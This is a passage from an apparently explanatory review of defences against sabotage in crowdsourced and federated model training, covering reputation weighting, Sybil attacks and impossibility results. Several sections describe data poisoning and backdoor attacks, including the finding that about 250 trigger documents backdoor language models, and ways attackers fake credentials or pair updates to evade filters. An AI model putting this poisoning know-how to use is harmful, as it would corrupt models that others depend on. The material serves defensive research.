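The Wine dataset gives 13 measurements for each of 178 wines, which a small neural network sorts into three classes. Zahn and colleagues corrupted a share of the training samples by randomly changing their labels to a wrong class. The table shows the error rate on test data.

| Method | No bad data | 10% bad | 20% bad | 30% bad | 40% bad | 50% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
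| Equal weights | 1.9% | 9.3% | 14.8% | 25.0% | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Krum | 2.3% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 27.4% | 42.7% |
| ANML | 2.9% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 3.8% | 12.1% | 26.8% |

With no bad data, the defence reduces accuracy because it still discards 30% of the samples, all of them correct. This doesn't explain why ANML did worse than Krum, which discards just as many. The gap may be due to chance, since elsewhere in the paper equal weighting has an error of 2.3% on clean data and a version that falls back on Krum has 3.6%.

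As with the ten votes, ANML is worth using only if attacks are frequent enough. On these figures, it adds 1.0 percentage point of error to a clean training run and removes 21.2 points from a run with 30% bad data. If every attack were that size, ANML would reduce average error if more than about one run in 22 were attacked.

The main test also suits the method because ANML discards 30% of the samples and 30% of them are bad, so a perfect ranking would remove all the bad data and nothing else. If 40% were bad, even a perfect ranking would leave one in seven of the remaining samples bad. An operator does not know in advance how much to discard.

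On larger datasets, again with 30% bad data, the benefit varied widely:

| Dataset | Samples | Equal weights | Krum | ANML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (handwritten numerals) | 1,797 | 27.3% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Covertype (types of forest) | 20,000 | 29.3% | 34.1% | 28.8% |
| Adult Census (income) | 32,561 | 18.9% | 17.7% | 17.3% |

ANML removed most of the error on Digits, but only 0.5 percentage points on Covertype and 1.6 on Adult Census. On Covertype, Krum did worse than no defence. Zahn and colleagues think Krum treated hard but correct examples as outliers, while some of the corrupted ones looked normal. They have not tested ANML on a dataset close to the size of a language model's training set.

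Another of their experiments supports scoring contributors as well as samples. Ten participants in federated learning held the Digits data, and four of them were malicious. When the wrong labels were obvious, judging each sample separately improved results by 57.5%, and judging whole contributors improved them by 74.3%. When the wrong labels were all easy to confuse with the right ones, judging samples improved results by only 16.7%, and judging contributors improved them by 87.8%. A single plausible mistake is hard to recognise, but a contributor who makes the same kind of mistake throughout leaves a pattern. The pattern would be much weaker if a saboteur hid a few bad samples among many good ones.

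### How accurate the scores must be

Zahn and colleagues generated all of ANML's reputation scores by computer rather than taking them from real people's records. In the main tests, a bad contributor had a 25% chance of a moderate score, between 0.40 and 0.55, and otherwise got a low one. Half of the good contributors had scores between 0.65 and 0.85. The tests therefore show how much accurate scores help, but not whether an operator can obtain them.

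The team also varied how closely v × r tracked data quality. A correlation of 0 means the scores are noise, and 1 means they are perfect. The table shows how much each version of ANML reduced error on Wine compared with Krum alone. Negative values mean error increased.

| Correlation with quality | Scores multiplied | Blend | Blend with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −79% | −5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | −31% | +8% | 0% |
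| 0.5 | +6% | +25% | +14% |
| 0.7 | +40% | +45% | +35% |
| 1 | +80% | +80% | +80% |

Multiplied scores helped only when the correlation exceeded about 0.5. The blend worked at lower correlations and slightly outperformed Krum even at 0.3. Zahn and colleagues call 0.7 realistic for scientific credentials such as publications and verified affiliations, but their simulation assumes this figure, and an anonymous crowd has few such credentials.

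Reputation alone did little. Ranking samples by r reduced error by 18.1% compared with Krum on the Wine dataset and made no difference on a breast cancer dataset. Multiplying r by v reduced error by 58.3% and 44.0%, respectively. Using two signals helps more than using one if their errors are independent, as they seem to be in this simulation. In practice, both signals may come from the same journals and institutions, in which case the second adds less.

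### Faked credentials and the fallback rule

The version with a fallback guards against faked credentials by checking whether they agree with the gradients. It calculates the correlation between q and v × r across all samples. If the correlation exceeds 0.3, it uses the blend. Otherwise, it ignores the credentials and uses Krum alone.

Zahn and colleagues tried four attacks on the Wine data, with 30% of the samples malicious. In two of them, the attackers disguised their wrong labels by choosing classes that are easy to confuse and shifting the wine's measurements towards the false class, so that the gradients looked normal. In the joint attack, they also faked credentials, which gave 60% of the attackers high scores for both verification and reputation.

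| Attack | Equal weights | Krum | Blend | Blend with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels only | 29.1% | 9.3% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Wrong labels, faked credentials | 29.1% | 9.3% | 20.5% | 9.3% |
| Disguised labels | 26.1% | 9.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Disguised labels, faked credentials | 26.1% | 9.0% | 15.4% | 9.0% |

Attackers gained little by disguising their labels while their credentials stayed low. Faking credentials sharply raised the blend's error. It also eliminated the agreement between credentials and gradients. Their correlation fell to −0.02 in the joint attack, and the rule fell back to Krum in every trial.

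The fallback limits the damage, but attackers who fake credentials still remove the whole benefit of reputation and verification, raising error from about 2% to 9%. Zahn and colleagues say that this version never does worse than the best available baseline, but they prove only that it matches Krum when it falls back to Krum. On Covertype, Krum did worse than equal weighting.

A small attack could also get past the check. Malicious samples made up 30% of the data in these tests, enough to disrupt a correlation calculated over the whole dataset. If one sample in ten thousand were malicious and had faked credentials, the correlation would barely change and ANML would keep using the blend.

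### Novices and experts

Another test divided the data equally among attackers, novices, intermediate contributors and experts. The three honest groups had different credentials, but the test's description doesn't mention any difference in how often their labels were right.

| | Krum | ANML |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' samples selected | 31% | 0% |
| Novices' samples selected | 75% | 78% |
| Experts' samples selected | 88% | 100% |
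| Error rate | 15.5% | 8.6% |

Novices appear to do slightly better under ANML than under Krum. But almost every honest sample that ANML rejected came from a novice, whereas Krum spread its mistakes across the groups. ANML keeps 70% of the data, so after dropping the attackers' 25% it had to drop another 5%. Novices supplied a quarter of the data and had 22% of their samples rejected, which is 5.5% of all the data and enough to account for the whole extra 5%.

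The 78% figure also depends on attackers supplying most of the discarded data. With no attackers and three equal groups of honest contributors, the same cut would still remove 30% of the data. If all of that data came from novices, they would lose 90% of their samples.

The fallback version has a safeguard for clean data, which skips the cut only if v × r exceeds 0.35 for every sample. It would not help here, because the novices in this test had at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. In an open crowd, a single such contributor would disable the safeguard.

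### Reputation from model updates

ANML relies on credentials from outside the training process. Federated learning servers often lack such credentials, so researchers have tried to derive each contributor's reputation from the updates they send.

In *CONTRA* (2021), Awan, Luo and Li showed why Krum alone is a weak defence there. They simulated 100 participants training a model to read handwritten digits, with attackers who relabelled one digit as another. With Krum in use and 10% of participants malicious, the model made the attackers' chosen mistake on 14% of the targeted images when everyone had similar data. This rose to 38% when participants had very different data, because honest updates no longer lay close together.

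CONTRA instead treats similarity between participants as a sign of sabotage, because attackers who share a goal push the model in the same direction, while honest participants with varied data push it in somewhat different directions. The server adds up each participant's past updates and measures the cosine similarity between these totals, which is 1 for two totals that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A participant's alignment τ is the average of their k highest similarities, where k depends on how many attackers the operator expects.

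The server then penalises high alignment in two ways. It multiplies the participant's update by a factor based on 1 − τ, which is 0.05 for an alignment of 0.95 and 0.60 for an alignment of 0.40. Further steps rescale these values and widen the gaps between them. The server also keeps a reputation score that starts at 1, loses 0.1 in each round where alignment exceeds a threshold, and gains 0.1 otherwise. Participants with higher scores are more likely to take part in the next round. CONTRA lowers the scores of people who agree too closely, which is the reverse of consensus-based scoring.

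Awan and colleagues compared CONTRA with FoolsGold, an earlier method built on the same idea, on two image datasets and one loan dataset, with 5% to 50% of participants malicious. CONTRA averaged 80.8% accuracy and let through 0.9% of the mistakes the attackers intended. FoolsGold averaged 76.3% accuracy and let through 3.2%, partly because it penalised honest participants who happened to have similar data.

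CONTRA looks for attackers whose updates resemble each other, so it copes worse with one attacker than with twenty. In the digit test, twenty attackers succeeded on 1.9% of their targets and a single one on 8.43%. Adding a form of Krum, which catches outliers, cut the lone attacker's success rate to 2.7%. Attackers could also work in pairs, adding a disturbance to one update and subtracting it from the other, so that the updates look different but their sum is unchanged. Awan and colleagues describe this attack but don't test a defence against it.

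Chu, Garcia-Recuero and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Federated Sensitive Topic Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, score participants by how often parts of their updates are outliers. Their browser extension learns from its users to recognise web pages on sensitive subjects such as health and religion. For every parameter of the model, the server compares the values that participants sent and replaces outlying ones with the median. If it accepts P of a participant's values and replaces N, the participant's score for that round is

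(0.3P + 1) / (0.3P + 0.7N + 2)

This is the Beta estimate used for gold questions, except that a rejection counts more than twice as much as an acceptance. A participant with 1,000 values scores 0.79 if the server replaces 100 of them, and 0.30 if it replaces 500. The overall reputation is an average over recent rounds, weighted toward the latest. At the default setting, the latest round makes up about 40% of the score and a round five steps back about 3%, so neither a good nor a bad record lasts long.

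Finally, the server rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and uses them as weights. The lowest-scoring participant therefore has no influence in that round, even if everyone is honest.

When three of ten simulated participants were malicious, this method was more accurate than six alternatives. It led by at least 1.4% when the attackers changed labels and by at least 3.5% when they planted a *backdoor*, a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Chu and colleagues then recruited 50 people to label pages about COVID-19. The resulting model classified 80.36% of pages correctly, compared with 53.13% for an older classifier trained on pages from before the pandemic. The newer labels alone could explain this improvement. Most of the volunteers had middling scores and a few had very low ones, and Chu and colleagues attribute the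 spread to different ideas of what counts as sensitive.

### Newer systems for federated learning

*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) combines weighting with gating. The server scores participants on how consistent their updates are over time, how far their updates lie from those of others, and how regularly they take part. Participants whose reputation R reaches a threshold Θ get full weight, those between Θ/2 and Θ get a weight of R/Θ, and the server excludes the rest. An honest participant with unusual data may therefore lose only some influence. Younesi and colleagues report up to 16% more robustness than competing methods in tests with 100 participants, up to 30% of them malicious. Oddly, the formula for Θ subtracts a term that grows with the share of suspicious updates, so the threshold becomes more lenient as the attack grows.

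*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) tests this more directly by running the same filter with and without reputation. The filter averages each update with its nearest neighbours, then applies a version of Krum that keeps the most central results. In the reputation version, neighbours with better records count for more in the average, and workers gain reputation when the filter keeps their updates.

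Six of their 20 workers were malicious. Under two kinds of backdoor attack, on three image datasets, the results were:

| | Attackers caught | Honest workers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Filter without reputation | 95–99% | 24–26% |
| Filter with reputation | 96–99% | 22–26% |

Reputation therefore added almost nothing to detection. Both versions caught nearly all the attackers and rejected three or four of the 14 honest workers in a typical round. Under another attack, which aimed to make the model worse overall, Bouchiha and Blanc report that the reputation version wrongly flagged at most 0.4% of honest workers. That figure is hard to reconcile with their description of the filter, which keeps 13 of 20 updates and so must reject at least one of the 14 honest workers, or 7%. With 100 workers instead of 20, the share of attackers caught fell from 96% to 86%.

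The results also depended heavily on how the operator measured good work. An earlier reputation system in the same comparison scores workers by how much their updates improve accuracy on a set of test examples. It caught only 18% of the attackers in one backdoor test, because a backdoor doesn't change the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

In a further simulation, Bouchiha and Blanc report final reputations of about 0.8 for honest workers and less than 0.1 for malicious ones. They accepted or rejected each worker at random according to the rates they had measured, which spread the false alarms evenly and gave every honest worker a similar score. In a real system, a hospital with unusual patients would probably trigger false alarms round after round, and its reputation would sink towards the attackers'.

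### What 250 documents imply

Apart from CONTRA's lone saboteur, the attackers in these experiments made up between 5% and 50% of the participants or supplied a similar share of the data. Attacks on language models can succeed with a far smaller share. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the poisoning experiment mentioned earlier, in which they trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents teaching them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every model size. They worked just as well on the largest models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the poison made up a much smaller share of their data.

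All documents had equal weight in that experiment. A rough calculation shows what reputation weighting might add. Suppose that ordinary documents have a weight of 1, poisoned ones have a weight w, and the operator includes each document in training with a probability equal to its weight. For an average of 250 poisoned documents to get through, the attacker has to supply 250 / w:

| Weight of the poisoned documents | Documents needed (arithmetic) |
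|---|---|
| 1 | 250 |
| 0.3 | about 833 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 25,000 |

This extrapolation is untested. It is most plausible if the operator samples documents for a single training pass, because the model would then train on about 250 of the 833 documents at full strength, much as in the original experiment. If the operator scaled the loss instead, the model would train on all 833 documents at reduced strength, and their combined effect might not match that of 250 at full strength.

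If the arithmetic is roughly right, a weight of 0.3 is a poor defence against this kind of attack, because the saboteur only has to produce another 583 documents, which a program can write in minutes. Making the attack difficult would take a weight closer to 0.01, and honest newcomers with the same score would then need a hundred documents to have the influence of one document at full weight.

A gate excludes every document from contributors below a reputation threshold, so it can stop an attack that a moderate weight would only slow down. It also excludes honest contributors below the threshold, and there are limits to how well any rule can tell them from saboteurs. A saboteur who has built or bought a record good enough to pass the gate still needs about 250 documents for the attack.

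## Can sabotage be resisted without discarding honest contributions?

Resisting sabotage means losing some honest contributions, but part of that loss is avoidable. Some of it occurs only because people can open as many anonymous accounts as they like, and an operator can prevent much of this by checking identities. The rest occurs because an honest person with unusual data or opinions can submit exactly what a saboteur would, and knowing who sent it doesn't settle whether it was sabotage.

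Researchers have proved limits of both kinds in simplified models, mostly for the worst case. Some of the assumptions behind these proofs don't always hold in real systems, so the limits may not apply there.

### Counting people without an authority

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked whether a computer can tell how many separate parties it is dealing with when it knows them only by their messages. In his model, every honest party presents one identity, but a dishonest party may present several. If no trusted agency certifies identities, the computer can either test each one itself or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for others.

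A test of whether accounts belong to different people must require something one party could not do alone, such as solving many puzzles at once. It must also be easy enough for the honest participant with the least computing power, so an attacker with 50 times that power can pass as 50 people. Even this limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use the same computer to pass under any number of names, one after another.

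Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones creates another opening. If the rule admits anyone with ten vouches, ten conspirators can admit any number of fakes. A lone attacker with an ordinary computer could also get 100 names accepted if 1,000 honest participants run their tests at different times, by presenting a different name to each group of ten.

Douceur concludes that, without an agency to certify them, identities are dependable only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at the same time, and the number of vouches required exceeds the number of dishonest participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic for a large system.

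Counting accounts is not a safe way to decide a vote when the operator cannot tell how many people control them, because one person may control all thirteen of the new accounts that could win the ten-vote example.

The proof no longer applies once some authority ties accounts to people. This authority can be indirect. Douceur mentions a storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the organisation that allocates those addresses. He warned that a planned privacy change to the addresses would weaken the system's defence, although the change had nothing to do with storage. LipschiTrust similarly depends on email providers.

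### The cost of free names

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when people can freely drop a bad reputation. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each round and choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets 1 point, and if neither does, both get 0. If only one cooperates, that person loses 1 point and the other gains 2. Everyone can see the whole record attached to a name. After each round, a share α of the population leaves for good and an equal number of newcomers arrive.

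When names are permanent, a population can sustain full cooperation by refusing to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round. If people can freely change names, a cheater can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer. In theory, people could deter this by agreeing to stop cooperating forever after a single act of cheating, but one accidental key press would then end cooperation for everyone.

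A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues". Established members cheat some of the newcomers they meet, and the newcomers put up with it because their treatment improves once they have a record. Suppose α is 0.1, so that people stay for ten rounds on average. Cheating a fellow member brings one extra point, which means that starting again under a new name must cost at least one point. With a very large population and very few mistakes, Friedman and Resnick's formula requires members to cheat 58.5% of the newcomers they meet. The cost of starting again is then:

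- 2 × 0.9 × 0.585 = 1.05 points, because a newcomer has a 90% chance of meeting an established member and loses 2 points when cheated;
- 0.1 × 0.585 = 0.06 points, because a newcomer also misses the chance to cheat other newcomers.

The total is 1.11 points. A cheat has a 90% chance of still being there in the next round, so the expected loss is 1 point, just enough to cancel the gain.

The dues are wasteful because a newcomer loses 2 points whenever a member gains 1. Average welfare falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), a loss of 5.3% when α is 0.1 and 11.1% when it is 0.2. Friedman and Resnick prove that, for α below 0.3, no stable arrangement does noticeably better if the population is large and mistakes are rare but do occur.

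The proof has two main steps. First, established members must on average do enough better than newcomers that they wouldn't gain by cheating and returning under a new name. Second, the least wasteful way to create that gap is for members to take from newcomers, because the members then recover part of what the newcomers lose. The community could waive these dues after any round without cheating, but mistakes would make such rounds very rare. If 1,000 people each make a mistake 1% of the time, only about one round in 23,000 is free of mistakes.

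In a training system, the dues take the form of a low starting weight, which deters people who want to benefit from a good reputation later. It may not deter a saboteur who only wants to damage the AI model once. The dues model also assumes that people discover cheating only after it has done harm, but an operator can sometimes check data before training on it. Where those checks are reliable, the operator doesn't need to protect itself by giving newcomers a low starting weight.

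### Entry fees and irreplaceable pseudonyms

An entry fee for each new name can replace the dues. The fee itself wastes nothing, because whoever collects it gains what the newcomer pays. But people differ in how much a fee hurts them. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, α is 0.1 and wealthy people feel a fee only 1% as strongly as poor people do. A fee large enough to deter a wealthy person from cheating to gain one point would be worth about 111 points to a poor person, who can expect at most ten points from their entire stay and so would never join.

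Friedman and Resnick's other remedy is to give each person one permanent pseudonym per community. An intermediary checks who the person is but does not learn which pseudonym they use. Friedman and Resnick compare the cryptography to signing a sealed envelope. The person writes a new name on a sheet of paper and seals it in an envelope with carbon paper. The intermediary checks that this person has not had a pseudonym before, then signs the outside of the envelope. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet, which the person can then show to the community.

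In Friedman and Resnick's model, signed pseudonyms restore full cooperation apart from accidental mistakes. Newcomers with a signed pseudonym can expect good treatment from the start, because a bad record would stay with them. An intermediary could still guess who is behind a name that appears just after a signing, so Friedman and Resnick suggest waiting a random time before using the name.

The remedy needs an intermediary who can tell real people apart, and Douceur's proof assumes no such authority exists. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) examines a related approach to abuse in online communities.

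### Copying a whole network

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) shows that, without identity checks, no symmetric formula for scoring a network of vouches can make fake accounts useless. Traupman explains that a formula is symmetric if relabelling the accounts leaves the scores unchanged. Such a formula uses only the pattern of links and gives no account a special status.

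A symmetric reputation formula is vulnerable because a saboteur can copy the pattern of vouching between accounts. Suppose a community has 50 accounts, with Rosa's ranked highest and Sam's lowest. Sam opens 50 new accounts and has them vouch for one another exactly as the original 50 do. The two networks are identical, and swapping the account names between them changes nothing. The formula must therefore give the fake Rosa the same score as the real one, so Sam now owns an account that nobody outranks. Jagabathula and colleagues' third theorem about crowdsourced labels relies on a similar ambiguity.

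A reputation system can resist fake accounts by measuring trust from a chosen starting point. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which scores based on paths or flows are *sybilproof*, so that nobody can improve their standing by creating fake accounts. One such score treats each vouch as a pipe with a limited capacity and measures how much trust could flow from a trusted account to the one being scored. Suppose at most 2 units can reach Omar, who then vouches for 100 fake accounts. If nobody else vouches for them, any trust they receive must pass through Omar, so none of them can score more than 2.

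This protects a ranking but not a vote, because 100 fakes with a weight of 2 each would have a combined weight of 200. A voting system would need to calculate a single flow to all voters together, so that Omar and his fakes had to share a total weight of 2. LipschiTrust likewise bounds the total trust that one user's vouches can create.

The drawback of a starting point is that someone has to choose it, and honest people with no link to it receive a score of zero, as Gus does under LipschiTrust.

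Impossibility results of this kind can depend on the definition of a successful attack. In another such result, Seuken and Parkes concluded that reputation systems with three particular properties could not prevent highly profitable Sybil attacks. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues prove that this result does not hold under a more rigorous definition of the attacker's benefit.

### Information lost from each honest rater

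In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami (2008) quantify what honest people lose. They model a recommender system that uses other people's ratings to predict whether a user will like an item. If the user later rates the item, the system can calculate whether each earlier rating made its prediction better or worse.

In "The Information Cost of Manipulation-Resistance in Recommender Systems", Resnick and Sami call a system (n, c)-robust if an attacker with at most n fake accounts can do no more than c total damage to its predictions across all items, counting only the immediate effect of each rating. They prove that any such system must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information at least proportional to log(n/c) from each honest rater. Their own algorithm discards at most a constant multiple of this amount, so the bound can be raised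 by no more than a constant factor.

The core of the proof is that a well-informed rater and a random guesser look alike at first. Suppose 1,024 fake accounts guess at random whether a user will like each item. About 512 of them will have a perfect record after one item, and about one will after ten. To keep lucky guessers from gaining influence, an operator therefore has to wait for about ten ratings before giving any rater influence, even an honest one who is always right.

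Someone who is right less often has to wait longer, because each rating is weaker evidence of skill. If both answers are equally common, a rating carries one bit of information when the rater is always right and about 0.03 bits when the rater is right 60% of the time. The following estimates show how many ratings supply log₂(n) bits. They set c to 1 and omit the theorem's constant, so the comparisons between them are more meaningful than the exact numbers.

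| Rater's accuracy | Ratings lost with 1,000 fakes (arithmetic) | Ratings lost with 1,000,000 fakes (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 20 |
| 80% | 36 | 72 |
| 60% | 343 | 686 |

Multiplying the number of fakes by a thousand only doubles the loss. The loss is a total for the rater's whole time in the system, so someone with 80% accuracy who submits 10,000 ratings would hardly notice losing 72, but someone who submits 20 would lose them all. If the number of fakes is unlimited, the system has to discard everything that honest raters contribute.

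An operator can reduce the loss by making fake accounts scarce, by using evidence other than ratings to establish that someone is competent, or by setting a higher c and accepting more damage.

*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) gives a more hopeful result for people who repeatedly decide whether to interact with one another. Its protocol limits the harm from each malicious user, and each user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the average number of interactions. If the loss grew with the square root of that number, for example, it would be 10 for 100 interactions and 100 for 10,000, so the share lost would fall from 10% to 1%. The guarantee covers every group of honest users at the same time, including groups with incompatible tastes. This is compatible with Resnick and Sami's bound because Christiano limits the harm per malicious user, whereas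 they limit the combined harm from all the fakes.

### Honest participants with different data

Sabotage can be hard to recognise even if every account belongs to a different person. Suppose nine phones in a federated learning system each send an update of 0 and a tenth sends 10. If the tenth phone's owner is honest, the correct average is 1. If the owner is a saboteur, the correct average is that of the other nine, which is 0. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so any result it calculates will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

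The proof in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses the same idea. ("Byzantine" participants may send anything.) It constructs two training problems that have different best models, but a robust server computes the same result for both.

The server could safely ignore the tenth phone if honest updates were guaranteed to differ by less than 10. Allouah and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, explain that meaningful guarantees are impossible without some limit on how much honest participants differ. They add that a single fixed limit may not hold even in least-squares regression, the standard way to fit a line to data. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) states that when honest participants do not differ in the relevant sense, saboteurs cannot deviate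 without standing out.

Defences can discard honest contributions even when there are no saboteurs. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example that amounts to 51 participants sending −1 and 50 sending +1. The average is close to 0, but Krum and the median both return −1, which leaves out almost half the participants.

They also tested several defences on a model that reads handwritten digits. The table shows its accuracy:

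| Rule for combining updates | Similar data, no saboteurs | Different data, no saboteurs | Different data, 20% saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Median of each parameter | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

In the tests without saboteurs, some digits were much rarer than others. When participants held different digits, Krum and the two medians learned only the two or three most common ones. In the last test, all digits were equally common, and five of the 25 participants were saboteurs who copied the updates of one honest participant. A copied update contains nothing false, so a filter cannot tell it from the original. The copies gave one honest person's data six times its proper influence. Against this attack, every defence did worse than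 a plain average.

Centred clipping came closest to the average. It keeps every update but shortens those that lie far from a starting estimate, so none can pull the result too far. Its results suggest that an operator can avoid much of the loss by limiting each contribution's influence instead of choosing which contributions to keep.

Karimireddy and colleagues also propose *bucketing*, which shuffles the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies a rule such as Krum to the averages. With groups of four, the squared differences between honest inputs fall to about a quarter. However, one saboteur contaminates a whole group, so 5% of participants can spoil up to 20% of the inputs. The expected squared error is then at most

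c × δ × ρ²

where δ is the share of saboteurs, ρ² measures how much honest updates differ, and c is a constant. The error disappears if there are no saboteurs or if honest updates are identical. Otherwise, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

Training can still reach the best model if honest contributors' data differ only mildly, or if the model has enough parameters to fit everyone's data. In the second case, the honest updates and the differences between them shrink towards zero as training approaches a model that fits everyone. Such a model can exist when one person labels cats and another labels dogs, but not when two people want opposite answers to the same question.

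### Annotators who want different answers

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how to train a model on feedback from k annotators with conflicting preferences. The aim is to maximise the average value that the annotators place on the model's answers. Annotators may misreport their preferences to pull the model towards what they want. A training method is *strategyproof* if honest reporting serves every annotator best, whatever the others report.

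Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two recent methods for learning from diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one, a single annotator can make the model almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

A strategyproof method, which gives contributors no incentive to lie, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case, however much data it has. The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options.

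Suppose a rule always follows Nadia, one of ten annotators. She values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The rule picks A, which has an average value of 0.1, although B would have given 0.999. Nobody can gain by lying, but only because the rule ignores the other nine. This is the extreme case of reputation weighting, in which one established contributor has all the weight. A rule that always chooses between the same two answers also fails when both are worthless and a third is good.

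The result covers a single batch of comparisons without payments for honest reporting, and it allows any combination of preferences and possible answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently, such as making them shorter without making them less thorough. That assumption often won't be true, since thorough answers tend to be long.

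Under that assumption, they estimate how much each annotator values each feature and take the median, with some allowance for uncertainty. Suppose five people want answers with formality levels of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The mean and the median are both 5. If the last person claims to want 100, the mean jumps to 23.2, but the median stays at 5. The median would also be 5 if that person sincerely wanted 100, so the protection against exaggeration also limits the influence of strong preferences that are sincere.

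The method is only approximately strategyproof. With n comparisons from each annotator and d features, the most that an annotator can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), provided that the comparisons cover the range of possible answers well. The loss in average value shrinks roughly in line with

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

again with a factor for coverage, which multiplies the second term. More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second. If their number doubles, each has to supply four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing.

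### What verified accounts would change

If an authority gave every contributor one permanent account, Douceur's attacker could no longer pass as 50 people, and Sam could not copy a whole network. Newcomers would not have to start with a low reputation to deter whitewashing, because nobody could return under a new name. The worst versions of these problems therefore come from free anonymous accounts and are not inherent in learning from a crowd.

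Verification would reduce the information loss in Resnick and Sami's model but not eliminate it, because real people can also conspire. With ten saboteurs, log₂(n) is about 3 bits, compared with 20 bits for a million fake accounts. If all 34,000 members that Exame counted in r/PoisonAI took part under their own names, log₂(n) would be about 15 bits.

The problems of the ten phones and the ten annotators would remain, since both already assume one identity per person. For factual data, the operator can reduce the ambiguity by checking the contribution itself, for example by having another laboratory repeat a measurement, but it cannot decide between sincere preferences this way. It has to choose how much influence a minority should have, and a saboteur who imitates that minority can share that influence.

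## What happens to newcomers?

Many newcomers leave before they have enough of a record for their work to count for much. A contributor with a low weight either gets less work or does the same work with little effect on the result. The cold-start loop occurs if the operator mainly checks the contributions that most affect the result. It then learns little about the newcomer, whose record grows slowly and whose weight stays low.

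### The wait for full weight

In this example, a newcomer is right 90% of the time, and the operator uses the Beta(1, 1) score and the log-odds weight. If the operator knew the newcomer's true accuracy, it would assign full weight, which is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. After five checked answers, the average record is 4.5 right and 0.5 wrong, which gives a weight of ln(5.5 / 1.5) = 1.30, or 59% of full weight. The last column shows how many answers the newcomer has to submit if the operator checks one in ten.

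| Checked answers | Weight | Share of full weight | Answers submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 25% | 10 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 59% | 50 |
| 20 | 1.85 | 84% | 200 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 96% | 1,000 |

These shares are for a newcomer with an exactly average record. Averaging the weights of all possible records gives slightly higher values, 63% after five checks and 89% after twenty.

The most accurate newcomers wait longest to receive the full weight they deserve. Someone who is right 99% of the time deserves a weight of 4.60 but has only 62% of that after twenty checked answers, because twenty answers are too few to distinguish 99% accuracy from 95%.

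Newcomers wait even longer if the operator also assigns tasks by weight. Suppose a contributor with full weight gets 100 tasks a week, others get a proportional share, and everyone gets at least 10. The newcomer with 90% accuracy then gets 10 tasks in the first week, about 25 in the second, 51 in the third and 70 in the fourth, and reaches 200 answers in the middle of the fifth week. With equal access to work, this would have taken two weeks. Without the minimum, the newcomer would never get any tasks.

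Bad luck can also end a newcomer's record early. One in ten newcomers with 90% accuracy gets the first checked answer wrong, which gives them a negative weight. If the operator then stops sending them work, it never learns that they are accurate.

### One or two claims at Facebook

Facebook ran into the cold-start problem when it asked users to fill gaps in a database of places, such as a café's phone number or opening hours. Users could suggest a value or vote on someone else's, and Facebook counted both as claims. *Predicting the quality of new contributors to the Facebook crowdsourcing system* (Eisenschlos, 2014) reports that contributors had historically needed a sufficient track record before their claims had any effect. Most people never built one, because the typical casual user made only one or two claims. If an operator checks one claim in ten at random, someone who makes two claims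 has an 81% chance that neither is checked.

Even so, casual users supplied most of the claims. Regular users of a special editing tool were less than 1% of contributors and supplied just over 10% of claims.

Eisenschlos therefore built a classifier to predict whether a first claim was correct without using the contributor's history. It used the contributor's demographics and Facebook habits, the type and popularity of the place, and the contributor's connection to the place. Human raters had found 57% of a random sample of new users' claims to be correct, so the old rule excluded about 57 correct claims for every 43 wrong ones. The classifier could select a set of claims of which more than 90% were correct, while keeping what Eisenschlos calls a "reasonable" share of the good ones. The selected claims then received a weight and went into the same calculation as everyone else's.

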